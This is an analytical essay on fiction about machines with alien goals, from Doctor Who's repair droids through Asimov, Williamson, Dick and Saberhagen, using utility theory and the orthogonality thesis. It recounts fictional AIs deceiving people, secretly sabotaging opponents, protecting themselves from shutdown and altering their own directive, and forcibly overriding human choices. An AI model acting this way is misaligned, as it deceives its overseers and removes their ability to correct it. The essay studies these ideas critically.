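# Fiction about minds with alien goals, and what it shows about goal-directed behaviour

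## What a utility function is and what makes one alien

For more than a century, writers have imagined minds that pursue goals no human would choose. These minds belong to robots, computers and extraterrestrials, and appear in novels, short fiction, television, games and webcomics. Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study the same subject by asking how an agent's goals lead to its actions. One of their main tools is the utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

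"The Girl in the Fireplace", a 2006 episode of the British television series *Doctor Who* written by Steven Moffat, depicts a mind with alien goals. The Doctor, a time traveller, steps through a fireplace on a derelict 51st-century spaceship into a bedroom in 18th-century France. A clockwork droid in a courtier's clothes has been scanning a little girl's brain. When she asks whether it wants her, it answers, "Not yet. You are incomplete," according to the transcript at TARDIS Guide.

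The droid is a repair machine. According to Doctor Who's *We did not have the parts*, a page on the programme's official site, an ion storm caused 82% systems failure aboard the ship, and the droids began repairing it with the crew's bodies. Tardis Wiki's *The Girl in the Fireplace* mentions a camera with a human eye and a human heart wired into the machinery. The ship still needs a computer, and the droids want to use the girl's brain once she is 37, the same age as the ship. She grows up to be Madame de Pompadour, mistress of Louis XV, and the last shot reveals that the ship is named the SS Madame de Pompadour.

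Nobody in this story is cruel. The droids want a working ship, and each horrible step follows from that.

### Agents, goals and expected utility

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an entity an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. This is rarely true of a rock but often true of a walking robot, though not when the robot's owner is recycling it for scrap metal. They admit the definition is shallow, but this helps with fiction, because readers can ask what a clockwork droid will do next without first settling whether it has an inner life. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also includes beliefs. Roughly, an artificial agent has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and it behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals.

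An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. The droids' final goal is a working ship, and getting the brain is an instrumental goal. This is easy to miss because a droid that comes through the fireplace with a blade looks much like one that wants brains for their own sake.

The numbers in a utility function measure preference. They need not stand for money or pleasure, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, they need not be selfish either: someone can prefer sacrificing his own life to letting his child die. Agents seldom get to pick an outcome directly, though. They pick actions, and an action may turn out in several ways. So the theory ranks actions by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

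EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an outcome, P(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, U(o) is the outcome's utility, and Σ means "add up over all the outcomes".

Suppose a human engineer and a repair droid are aboard the damaged ship. Each can wait for spare parts or use the crew as parts, and they agree on the odds. Waiting has a 30% chance of repairing the ship. Using the crew has a 90% chance; otherwise the crew fight off the attempt and the ship stays broken. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the episode.

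| | Ship repaired, crew alive | Ship adrift, crew alive | Ship repaired, crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the agent waits | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Probability if the agent uses the crew | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility for the engineer | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Utility for the droid | 10 | 0 | 10 |

For the engineer, waiting has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 and using the crew has 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6, so the engineer waits. For the droid, waiting has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3 and using the crew has 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the droid uses the crew. Neither has made a mistake about the facts or the arithmetic.

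If the chance that spare parts arrive rises to 95%, waiting is worth 9.5 to the droid, more than the 9 it expects from using the crew, so it leaves them alone. The droid places no value, positive or negative, on the crew, so it assigns the same 10 to two outcomes that the engineer puts at opposite ends of the scale.

Two agents can also rank every outcome in the same order and still choose differently, because the distances between the numbers matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against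 4. A mind might therefore share all of humanity's likes and dislikes, in the same order, and still act strangely because it weighs them differently.

An alien goal is a final goal that humans do not share and would not readily guess, whether its holder is a machine or an extraterrestrial. The formula does not exclude such goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory as a minimal theory of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate. Tarsney makes the same point about agents that maximise expected utility, which can have any ranking of final outcomes.

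A utility function is only a model, and some minds may not fit it. Korinek and Balwit note that humans pursue several values at once, with tensions between them that shift over time, and may behave in ways no utility function could produce. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that training or competition must turn every capable agent into a maximiser. The model fits a fictional machine with one overriding purpose much better than it fits a character with mixed feelings.

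### The orthogonality thesis

According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine's intelligence does not guarantee that it will notice something wrong with its priorities. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with "more or less any ...". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible mind. His examples include an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another that calculates decimal places of pi for ever. He means the thesis to cover even a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

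The main argument depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A mind with this skill searches for the plan that best serves its goal, and the search can serve one goal as well as another. More intelligence gives an agent better estimates of P(o|a) and more actions to choose from. It does not by itself change U(o), so a more intelligent droid would still look for brains and would be better at finding them.

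A sufficiently intelligent mind might discover that killing people is wrong and still not stop. David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher, held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the droid could learn every moral truth and carry on killing. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever fully grasps them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would rather face agony on a Tuesday than the mildest ache on any other day. That preference may be irrational, but it would not stop him from planning brilliantly.

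Bostrom acknowledges limits to the thesis. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Most importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. *Arguing orthogonality published form* tries to partly address this last limit by arguing for three claims. The first is that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical systems. The second is that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. The third is that the same holds for any superintelligence they build, directly or indirectly.

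*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) disputes the assumption, made so far in this section, that an agent's goal is separate from its picture of the world. An agent understands its goal in terms of what it believes exists, so when those beliefs change, the goal may change too, even if its wording stays the same. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would have to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left and no people to clip it. If it decides that the object doesn't count, it will stop well before turning the universe into paperclips. Technical definitions only postpone the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone who received an order today about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to guess what the person who wrote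 the order would have wanted.

The clockwork droids in Doctor Who need a part to repair their ship, the Madame de Pompadour. Because their memory banks are damaged, they look for the woman the ship is named after.

Totschnig considers another of his arguments incontrovertible, that a general intelligence would know that a goal needs some value behind it and would drop any goal that lacked one. This seems the weaker of his two arguments, because a mind can understand what a justification is, and that humans ask for one, without wanting one itself. His argument about meaning is harder to answer, but it offers little reassurance, because it implies that goals would be less stable without being more human. Totschnig accepts this consequence, and thinks that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of an obedient genie are unfounded.

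A newer objection concerns language models, which are AI systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that such a model absorbs human values along with human knowledge, so the thesis does not apply to it. He argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concedes that commentary on the paperclip thought experiment itself may be an exception. He adds that no agent could compute a realistic utility function, because even a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions.

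The counting argument is an objection to a mind that examines every possibility before it acts. It is a much weaker objection to one that takes shortcuts, as chess programs do, and a strange goal can guide a search that uses shortcuts. The values that language models absorb may well make them less alien than the machines of fiction, but this is consistent with orthogonality, which is only the claim that intelligence does not guarantee human values. Heylighen has described one way of making a mind, and a clockwork droid is made in a different way.

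### Hatred, literal obedience and other aims

Popular talk about dangerous machines often fails to distinguish between machines that hate us, servants that obey too literally, and minds that want something else.

The hating machine assigns high utility to human suffering or death for its own sake. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) find it in Hollywood thrillers, where the machine's explicit aim is to destroy or enslave humanity, and they think it a poor guide to the real risk. If such a machine were aboard the damaged ship, with a utility of 10 for a dead crew and 0 for a living one, using the crew would have an expected utility of 9, the same as it had for the droid. With so few spare parts, an onlooker could not tell the two machines apart. If the storeroom were full, the droid would fetch a part, but the hating machine would still kill the crew.

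Literal compliance means doing exactly what was asked when that differs from what was meant. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that prepares the family's meals, correctly infers that the pet is nutritious, and cooks it. Its designers failed to convey that a family values its pet for other reasons, so the robot does this without malice. Stanisław Lem shows the same fault affecting a whole civilisation in a story from the cycle of *The Star Diaries*. Tell Tale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* dates the story to 1954. The citizens give all power to a machine meant to bring harmony and prevent mass unemployment, and it turns them into shiny discs and arranges them in pleasant patterns. The clockwork droids are another example, since somebody built them to repair a ship, presumably for the benefit of the people aboard.

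A mind with alien goals might understand human wishes perfectly and have no interest in them, so there is no garbled order to correct. Its goal may come from evolution on another planet or from an accident in its making. Writers find such minds hard to portray. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the covers of old pulp magazines, where a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently hadn't considered why a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom thinks an evolved extraterrestrial would probably care about things such as food, injury or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, so writers may have to make it stranger than an extraterrestrial for it to be convincing.

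### From a definition to a story

The formula needs a list of actions, a list of outcomes and a probability for each, but it doesn't supply them. A storyteller has to supply them by choosing a goal and a setting, following the consequences and working out what the agent could actually do. The goal "repair the ship" doesn't mention eyes. The writer made them a possible spare part by giving the ship a broken camera and a dead crew. The writer also chose the odds to suit the plot, so the episode is not an observation of how real machines behave.

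For any story of this kind, a reader can ask what means the agent chooses, whether its goal lasts, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

The droids use whatever material is at hand, which fits instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. When the Doctor strands them in the 18th century, with no way back to the ship, they shut down rather than look for another purpose, so survival seems to have mattered to them only for the sake of the repairs.

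Predicting what an agent will do is harder. Bostrom lists three ways to do it: know what goal the designers successfully gave the agent, know the human mind it was copied from, or work out which means would serve almost any goal. The crew could have used the first to predict that the droids would keep repairing the ship, and with the third they might have foreseen that the droids would need material from somewhere. Neither method would have let anyone predict that the droids would go after a woman at Versailles, and even the Doctor leaves without learning why they wanted her.

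## Up to 1950: wishes granted literally and robots bound by laws

Long before anyone wrote about robots, people told stories about servants and spells that carry out requests literally. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. The golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend, in some tales keeps following an order even after this begins to cause damage. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and nearly drowns because he doesn't know how to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, factory machinery kills his son, and the son's employer offers the family £200 as compensation.

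AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI safety, describes fables of this kind as stories in which characters get what they literally ask for and fail to foresee the consequences. The requests are all carried out literally, but they have different faults. Midas asked for gold without mentioning that he also wanted to eat. The apprentice didn't say when to stop. The father in Jacobs's story didn't say where the money should come from.

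The broom is the most believable of these servants. If it is told to carry water and never told to stop, it will presumably keep going. The paw is harder to believe. A man can get £200 in many ways, and very few involve a death, so an indifferent power that took the easiest way would hardly ever choose this one. Either the paw is malicious or Jacobs chose the worst way for it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took these fables seriously as warnings. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the view that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, and so must stay under their control. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers with moves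 the programmers had not foreseen.

Wiener warned that people control things by watching the results and correcting them, so a machine that works faster than they can follow may finish before they know there is anything to correct. The apprentice might have drowned while searching his master's library for the right spell, even if it was there. Wiener also wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points in a way that loses the country.

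The bottle factory is a better argument than the fables, because an owner might really set that goal and it would produce unsold bottles. But the example also depends on the six months, because a badly worded wish does most of its harm when nobody can take it back. An owner who checked his warehouse every Friday would lose only a week's bottles.

### The Three Laws as a decision rule

In a passage that Roger Clarke quotes, Isaac Asimov described his robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". According to Clarke, Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts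 with either of the others. People have long discussed the laws outside fiction, and researchers have since drawn constitutions for robots from science fiction.

On a strict reading, the laws rank actions the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A robot would compare two actions by harm to humans, then by obedience only if they tie, and then by its own safety only if they tie again. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) gives an example that places the laws above a user's request to silence all fire alarms at night so that he can sleep. A robot that followed the ranking would refuse this order because carrying it out could let people burn.

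If each law could only be kept or broken, an ordinary utility function would reproduce their order of priority. It could subtract 4 for breaking the First Law, 2 for the Second and 1 for the Third. Breaking both lower laws would subtract only 3, so the robot would always protect the human. A ranking like this also avoids a problem that *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) finds in language models, which can rank one value above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first.

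The ranked laws are hard to apply because harm comes in degrees and is often only a risk. Suppose an owner orders a cup of tea. The robot has a one-in-a-million chance of scalding him if it brings the tea, and standing still is perfectly safe. If the First Law covers risks and the ranking is strict, the robot stands still. Almost any order carries some such risk, so the Second Law would hardly ever affect what the robot does. Asimov's robots do fetch things, so they must be ignoring small risks or weighing them against something.

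Someone also has to decide what the words in a law mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a dialogue in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, played a lift operator bound by the Three Laws. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and lock the couple in for their own safety. This decision followed the First Law under one reading of "harm", but most passengers would prefer a different reading.

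### A robot that runs in circles

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the first story to state the laws, is about a robot that gets stuck between two of them. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are sent to Mercury to reopen a mining station. The photocell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and the engineers need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their robot, Speedy, to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later it hasn't returned, and Donovan's map shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men get close, it recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

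Powell works out why. Donovan gave the order casually, so the pull of the Second Law is weak. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers strengthened the Third Law. Volcanic gas around the pool contains carbon monoxide, which attacks iron, and the danger grows as the robot approaches. At a certain distance the two laws cancel out.

A simple model, which is not in the story, gives the same result. Let r be Speedy's distance from the pool. The order pulls it inward with a constant strength a. The danger pushes it outward with a strength b/r², which grows as the robot gets closer. It stops moving in or out where the two are equal:

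a = b/r², so r = √(b/a)

With a = 4 and b = 100, the distance is √25 = 5.

| Distance from the pool | Pull of the order | Push of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 | Speedy moves out |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | Balance |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | Speedy moves in |

A robot that strays from the circle in either direction drifts back to it. If Donovan had given a firmer order, with a = 25, the distance would be √4 = 2, so Speedy would get closer to the selenium but still not reach it.

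The model also fits the men's first attempt at a rescue. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, because the acid gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, which raises b. If b rises from 100 to 400, the balance moves out from 5 to 10, then back as the gas drifts away. Speedy does run towards the men, then slows down and returns to its circle. Powell says, "We can only change the position of balance."

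The utility function U(r) = −ar − b/r describes the same robot. With a = 4 and b = 100, it gives −58 at a distance of 2, −40 at 5 and −50 at 10, with its maximum at 5. Speedy scores very well by this measure, but it rewards the robot for being near the pool and gives it nothing for bringing back selenium.

If the laws were strictly ranked, Speedy would never circle the pool. The Second Law outranks the Third, so the robot would head straight for the selenium, however casual the order and however corrosive the gas, and either bring it back or fall apart on the way. Its own safety would matter only when it had to choose between two equally good routes. Asimov needs the laws to vary in strength, so he has Powell explain that "positronic potentials" in the robot's brain settle conflicts between them. This is hard to reconcile with the wording Powell has just recited, in which self-protection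 gives way to any order.

Weights alone don't produce the circle either. Suppose Speedy compared whole plans, as the repair droid on the damaged ship did, and valued the selenium at 10. If it expected damage worth 15, it would stay at the station, and if it expected damage worth 6, it would fetch the selenium. It would never choose to circle the pool for hours, because that would cause some corrosion and gain nothing. The circle requires a robot that reacts to the push and pull of the moment without looking ahead. Even then, nothing in the model pushes it sideways, so it could just as well stand still. Asimov adds the running, which Powell explains as a robot's version of drunkenness.

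Powell breaks the balance by walking out into the sun, where his suit can protect him for only about 20 minutes, and calling for help. Speedy rescues him because the First Law overrides everything else. That law also forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction, so it would have applied from the start if Speedy had known that the men would die without selenium. But Donovan thought the errand was routine and never told Speedy what the selenium was for. This omission is probably the most realistic thing in the story. People often leave the reasons out of their instructions, and usually get away with it because the listener can guess them. Once Speedy has recovered, the men send it to a different pool with orders to get selenium at all costs, and it is back in 42 minutes.

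### When every answer does harm

*I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) collects this story with eight others. One of them, "Liar!", depends on what counts as harm. An unexplained manufacturing fault lets a robot called Herbie read minds, so it knows which answers will hurt people's feelings. It tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the colleague she loves is in love with her. It tells Peter Bogert, a mathematician, that the director has resigned and that Bogert will replace him. Neither is true, and Calvin finds out when her colleague mentions that he is getting married.

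Calvin then takes revenge by confronting Herbie with a dilemma. Bogert and the director want to know what went wrong when the company built Herbie, and Herbie knows. Telling them would hurt their pride, because a machine has solved what they could not, but saying nothing would also hurt them by withholding an answer they want. Calvin repeats both halves of the dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses, and it never speaks again.

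A rule that forbids every harmful action permits nothing when all the available actions are harmful. *ABHBench* (2026), a test of moral decisions by AI models, treats the laws as separate scales to avoid the conflicts that come from ranking them, and gives each option +1, 0 or −1 on each scale. That wouldn't resolve Herbie's conflict, which is within a single law, because speaking and staying silent would both score −1 for harmlessness.

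A rule to minimise harm would prevent Herbie's breakdown. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) sketches the Three Laws mathematically in roughly this way, as a requirement to act cautiously and minimise the ill-being of others. If speaking hurts the two men by 3 and silence hurts them by 4, Herbie should speak. There is nearly always a least bad option, and in a tie the robot can pick either. So Herbie breaks down because Asimov made the law a flat prohibition and gave the robot no way to cope with breaking it.

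The lies that lead up to it are odd as well. Herbie can read the colleague's mind, so it knows about the other woman, and it could surely work out that Calvin would hear of the engagement. Its lies spare her a disappointment at first but cause a much worse one later. Like Speedy, it seems to respond only to what is directly in front of it. The plot depends on this short-sightedness, but the underlying point holds without it. "Harm" can mean many things, and the more of them a robot counts, the more of its actions are forbidden.

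### From each human being to humanity

The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story of *I, Robot*, look much further ahead. In 2052, four Machines run the world's economy, one for each region. Small things have started to go wrong. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a plant in Tientsin is laying people off. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects members of an anti-Machine society of ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to ban the society.

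Calvin tells him that ignoring the instructions would make no difference, because a Machine treats disobedience as data and allows for it next time. If the right amount of steel is 110 tons and a director habitually makes 10% more than the Machine recommends, the Machine can recommend 100. So the Machines' mistakes must be deliberate. She thinks that because the Machines work for everyone, they have come to read the First Law as a ban on harm to humanity. Economic disruption would harm humanity most, and the most likely cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines. So they protect themselves, "for us", by making sure that their opponents lose factories and influence. They also keep this secret because knowing it would hurt people's pride, which is the same reason Herbie lied.

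Much of this reasoning holds up. If the Machines prevent great harm, then anything that threatens them risks allowing that harm, so they have a reason to survive even without the Third Law. Survival is an instrumental goal for them, as it was for the droids on the damaged ship.

The first step is the weak one. The First Law protects each human being, and nothing in it allows a Machine to ruin one man's business for the benefit of the rest. Calvin says that a Machine will do only minimal harm to an individual, and only to save a greater number, but this is a new rule that weighs harm to one person against harm to others. It looks like what Totschnig described, a goal that keeps its wording but changes its meaning. The new rule also leaves a lot open. Calvin says that humanity might be happiest in a farming society, or in one with rigid castes, and that the Machines would then take it there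 without telling anyone. Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* later gave the Three Laws to a machine with far greater powers.

There is also very little evidence that she is right. A Machine's only comment on the errors is "The matter admits of no explanation." A faulty Machine might say that, and so might one that had a different goal. Nobody can check, because engineers used each generation of brains to design the next, ten times over, and no human can follow the result. When Byerley asks how they can take the chance, Calvin says they must. Asimov gives her the last word, and a reader who trusts the Machines is trusting Asimov. Wiener would probably have been less relaxed. He thought that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and that complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

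### "With Folded Hands" and the Prime Directive

Jack Williamson imagined machines just as devoted to human welfare but came to a much bleaker conclusion. Astounding Science Fiction published his novelette "With Folded Hands" in July 1947, five years after "Runaround". Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* treats the novelette as an example of science fiction writers commenting on one another's stories. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* argues that Asimov's and Williamson's worlds grow out of the same basic rules.

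Williamson's humanoids are small black robots with a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They arrive in the town of Two Rivers and offer every household a free trial. Underhill, who sells clumsier robots, soon loses his business to them. After he runs a red light, a humanoid politely tells him that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

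In the text in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*, the humanoids apply the rule in Underhill's house. They fit doors that only they can open. He can't work the bath taps, because somebody might drown himself, or open the windows, because somebody might fall. They take away his tools. They offer the children soft plastic building blocks because wooden ones are too hard. His wife, Aurora, is delighted at first, since the humanoids cook, clean and do her hair. Then they keep her out of the kitchen because stoves and knives are dangerous, and stop her needlework because of the needles. They remove her novels because the characters are unhappy and get into dangerous situations. On planets that the humanoids have run for longer, they have also banned most active sports, and all science, because laboratories can produce dangerous things.

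A machine could end up behaving this way by following a reasonable instruction. Suppose that an evening of needlework is worth 5 to Aurora and carries a one in a thousand chance of an injury worth −100 to her. If she counts both, the evening is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so she sews. A humanoid counts only the injury. For it, sewing is worth −0.1 and sitting still is worth 0, so it takes the needle away. It would also take away a needle ten times as safe, because −0.01 is still less than 0. It would stop every activity that carries any risk, however much people enjoy it, because it doesn't count enjoyment.

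This is the strict First Law again, as in the example of the tea and the scalding, and it is the most solid idea in these stories. It doesn't depend on telepathy or a drunken robot, but it does require an agent that can enforce its conclusions with almost no expense or resistance. A safety inspector with the same priorities would have to stop somewhere, because he has a budget and people would stop listening to him.

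The Directive also tells the humanoids to serve and obey, and even puts those words first, but it doesn't say what should happen when an order conflicts with safety. Williamson has guarding win every time, so Underhill asks for doorknobs and doesn't get them. A different ranking would have led to a different story, perhaps one in which the humanoids helped people kill one another when ordered to.

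Adding happiness to the goal doesn't help much either. The humanoids say they exist to increase both happiness and safety, and they treat misery with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. A man who once crossed burning lava to stop them came out of the operating room with a silly grin, saying that he liked them. The humanoids claim that they can't injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". That exception might cover the operation on this man, who had just shot at somebody, but it doesn't cover operating on people who are merely unhappy, unless the humanoids don't regard the surgery as an injury. If a goal specifies that people should be contented but not how they should become so, surgery may well be the quickest way to achieve it. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" likewise didn't specify how the £200 he wished for should reach him.

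### Why nobody can switch the humanoids off

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented the humanoids. A war fought with weapons based on his discovery had wrecked his planet, Wing IV, and he no longer trusted human beings. He wanted machines that nobody could ever use for war or crime, so he built the Prime Directive into the foundations of the system and designed the system to defend it against change.

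Breaking a humanoid achieves nothing, because one great brain, the Central, controls them all from 109 light-years away from Two Rivers. The humanoids allow no one within three light-years of it. They remove memories and plans that threaten the Directive, so a conspirator may become a supporter overnight. They are especially careful to protect anyone who learns the science behind them, because that knowledge is dangerous.

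Sledge had exempted himself by ordering the humanoids not to touch him or interfere with him unless he asked. This worked until he tried to reach the relays that held the Directive, when the humanoids carried him to a ship and told him never to come back. This was reasonable from their point of view, because a changed Directive would guard people less well. By the standard of the present Directive, the change was a harm, and its inventor had become as dangerous as anyone else. Unlike Asimov's Machines, which have the Third Law, the humanoids have no rule requiring them to preserve themselves, but they do so because nobody else will do their job.

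In the end Sledge and Underhill build a beam device in the garage to destroy the Central from a distance. According to the encyclopedia article *With Folded Hands*, the beam fails and the humanoids operate on Sledge, who is happy afterwards. Underhill is left sitting with folded hands.

Williamson arranged some of this for effect. Sledge works alone on a dead continent, with no colleagues to question him, and he doesn't go to see how people live under the humanoids until they already run the planet. A trial in a single town would have shown him the trouble within a month. His decision to lock the Directive seems less contrived. Politicians and soldiers wanted machines without restrictions so that they could loot other planets, and if Sledge had left himself a way to change the Directive, they might have used it first.

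## 1950s to 1980s: single-purpose machines and minds that cannot be read

Williamson's humanoids announce their goal to everyone they meet. Over the next three decades, other writers invented machines with a single, well-known goal and characters who look for a way around it. Stanisław Lem instead wrote about a mind that people study for a century without finding out what it wants.

*The Aliens Are Us* (Lichfield, Adams and Brooks, 2016) debates Gideon Lichfield's claim that fictional aliens are mostly stand-ins for humans, and that the few exceptions are "enigmatic black boxes". Lem's minds fit this claim quite well, but the single-purpose machines don't, because a factory that can't stop delivering milk is neither a stand-in for a human nor a mystery. Aubrie Adams similarly questions whether the claim covers aliens that behave like animals or microbes.

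### The factory that keeps delivering

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories, mostly underground, still supplies the survivors of a world war with food, clothes and razor blades. The survivors want to run industry themselves, but the institute that controlled the network never passed on its knowledge, so nobody knows how to tell the factories that the war is over.

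In *Autofac* (text at Fandom), three men try to get the attention of a driverless delivery truck. They smash its load, and it unloads an identical one. They put the cartons back, and it tips them out again. Then they pretend the milk disgusts them, and the truck gives them a complaint form, on which they write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled". The word means nothing, so the factory sends a machine that can talk.

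This machine explains that the network will shut down when its production merely duplicates outside production. There is none, so the network continues. The survivors can't start producing milk without equipment, and the network controls all of it. It is also using up the minerals they would need to rebuild. The network keeps the condition for shutdown from ever arising just by doing its job, without resisting shutdown.

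This is the most convincing part of the story. Engineers could easily write such a rule, and it sounds prudent, since switching off the only supply of food during a war would starve people. They would only have to overlook the network's own effect on whether anyone else can produce anything.

Other things the network does are harder to explain by a goal of supplying people. It has already exhausted half a dozen minerals, but a planner aiming to make deliveries in 50 years' time would have rationed them. O'Neill, who leads the attempt to stop the network, flies over a colony of starving people who live too far from any factory to receive anything. The goal must be narrower, such as delivering goods to this district now.

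O'Neill finds a weakness when the machine mentions that raw materials are running low. Each factory has its own territory and normally ignores the others. The men get neighbouring factories to compete for scarce materials, and the factories go to war. This works because each factory seeks supplies for itself. If they had shared one goal, they could have divided the materials and carried on.

But the war doesn't change any factory's goal. In the ruins of one factory, the men find a hidden level still working. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* describes the ending, in which the nearly destroyed factory shoots out a torrent of metal seeds. The seeds will grow into new factories. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had been wondering whether automatic factories might develop an instinct for survival. They hardly need one, because they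 have to survive to keep delivering milk.

### Machines that destroy all life

Saberhagen's *Without a Thought* (1963) introduced the berserkers, spacefaring machines left over from an ancient war, whose basic command is to destroy all life. The one in this story is nearly as wide as New Jersey and can reduce a planet's surface to dust and steam in two days. In later stories, the berserkers have also wiped out their builders, apparently because the builders failed to exempt themselves from the command or because a malfunction removed the exemption.

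The berserker's enemies know its goal but can't predict its tactics, which they think depend on the random decay of atoms in a block inside it. Random choices can be sensible in a game like rock, paper, scissors, where an opponent can exploit any pattern. But the berserker also holds back when an attack would certainly have succeeded, and Saberhagen suggests that it may put avoiding predictability ahead of almost everything else. An agent that wanted only to destroy life would be unpredictable when this helped and would otherwise take the easy victory. The hesitation serves the plot by letting the hero survive.

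The hero, Del Murray, is alone in a small ship with Newton, an animal that resembles a dog with an ape's forelegs. The berserker has a beam that stops any human or electronic brain from planning. To find out whether the beam is working, the berserker proposes a simplified game of draughts. If Murray plays badly, it will know it can attack safely.

Murray could teach Newton to follow a card for each position, but an opponent that never made mistakes and never improved would look suspicious. So he makes a couple of hundred small boxes, one for each position, with a diagram on the lid and six beads of each colour inside. Each colour stands for a possible move. Newton finds the right box, draws a bead without looking and makes that move. After a loss, Newton throws away the beads it drew in that game.

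Suppose a box contains six blue beads for a good move and six orange beads for a bad one, and the bead drawn is removed after each loss. The chance of drawing orange starts at 50%. It falls to 5/11, about 45%, after one loss with orange, and to zero after six. A good move also loses a bead when a different mistake loses the game, so the method works only if bad moves lead to losses more often. Donald Michie, a British researcher, built a real machine like this in 1961, using about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses.

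The boxes lose the first four games and eventually draw every time. The berserker keeps adjusting its beam and never attacks, and then a third human ship arrives and the three ships destroy it. The berserker seems to have reasoned that only a working mind could learn the game, but the learning was in the boxes, so the improving play did not show that a mind was working.

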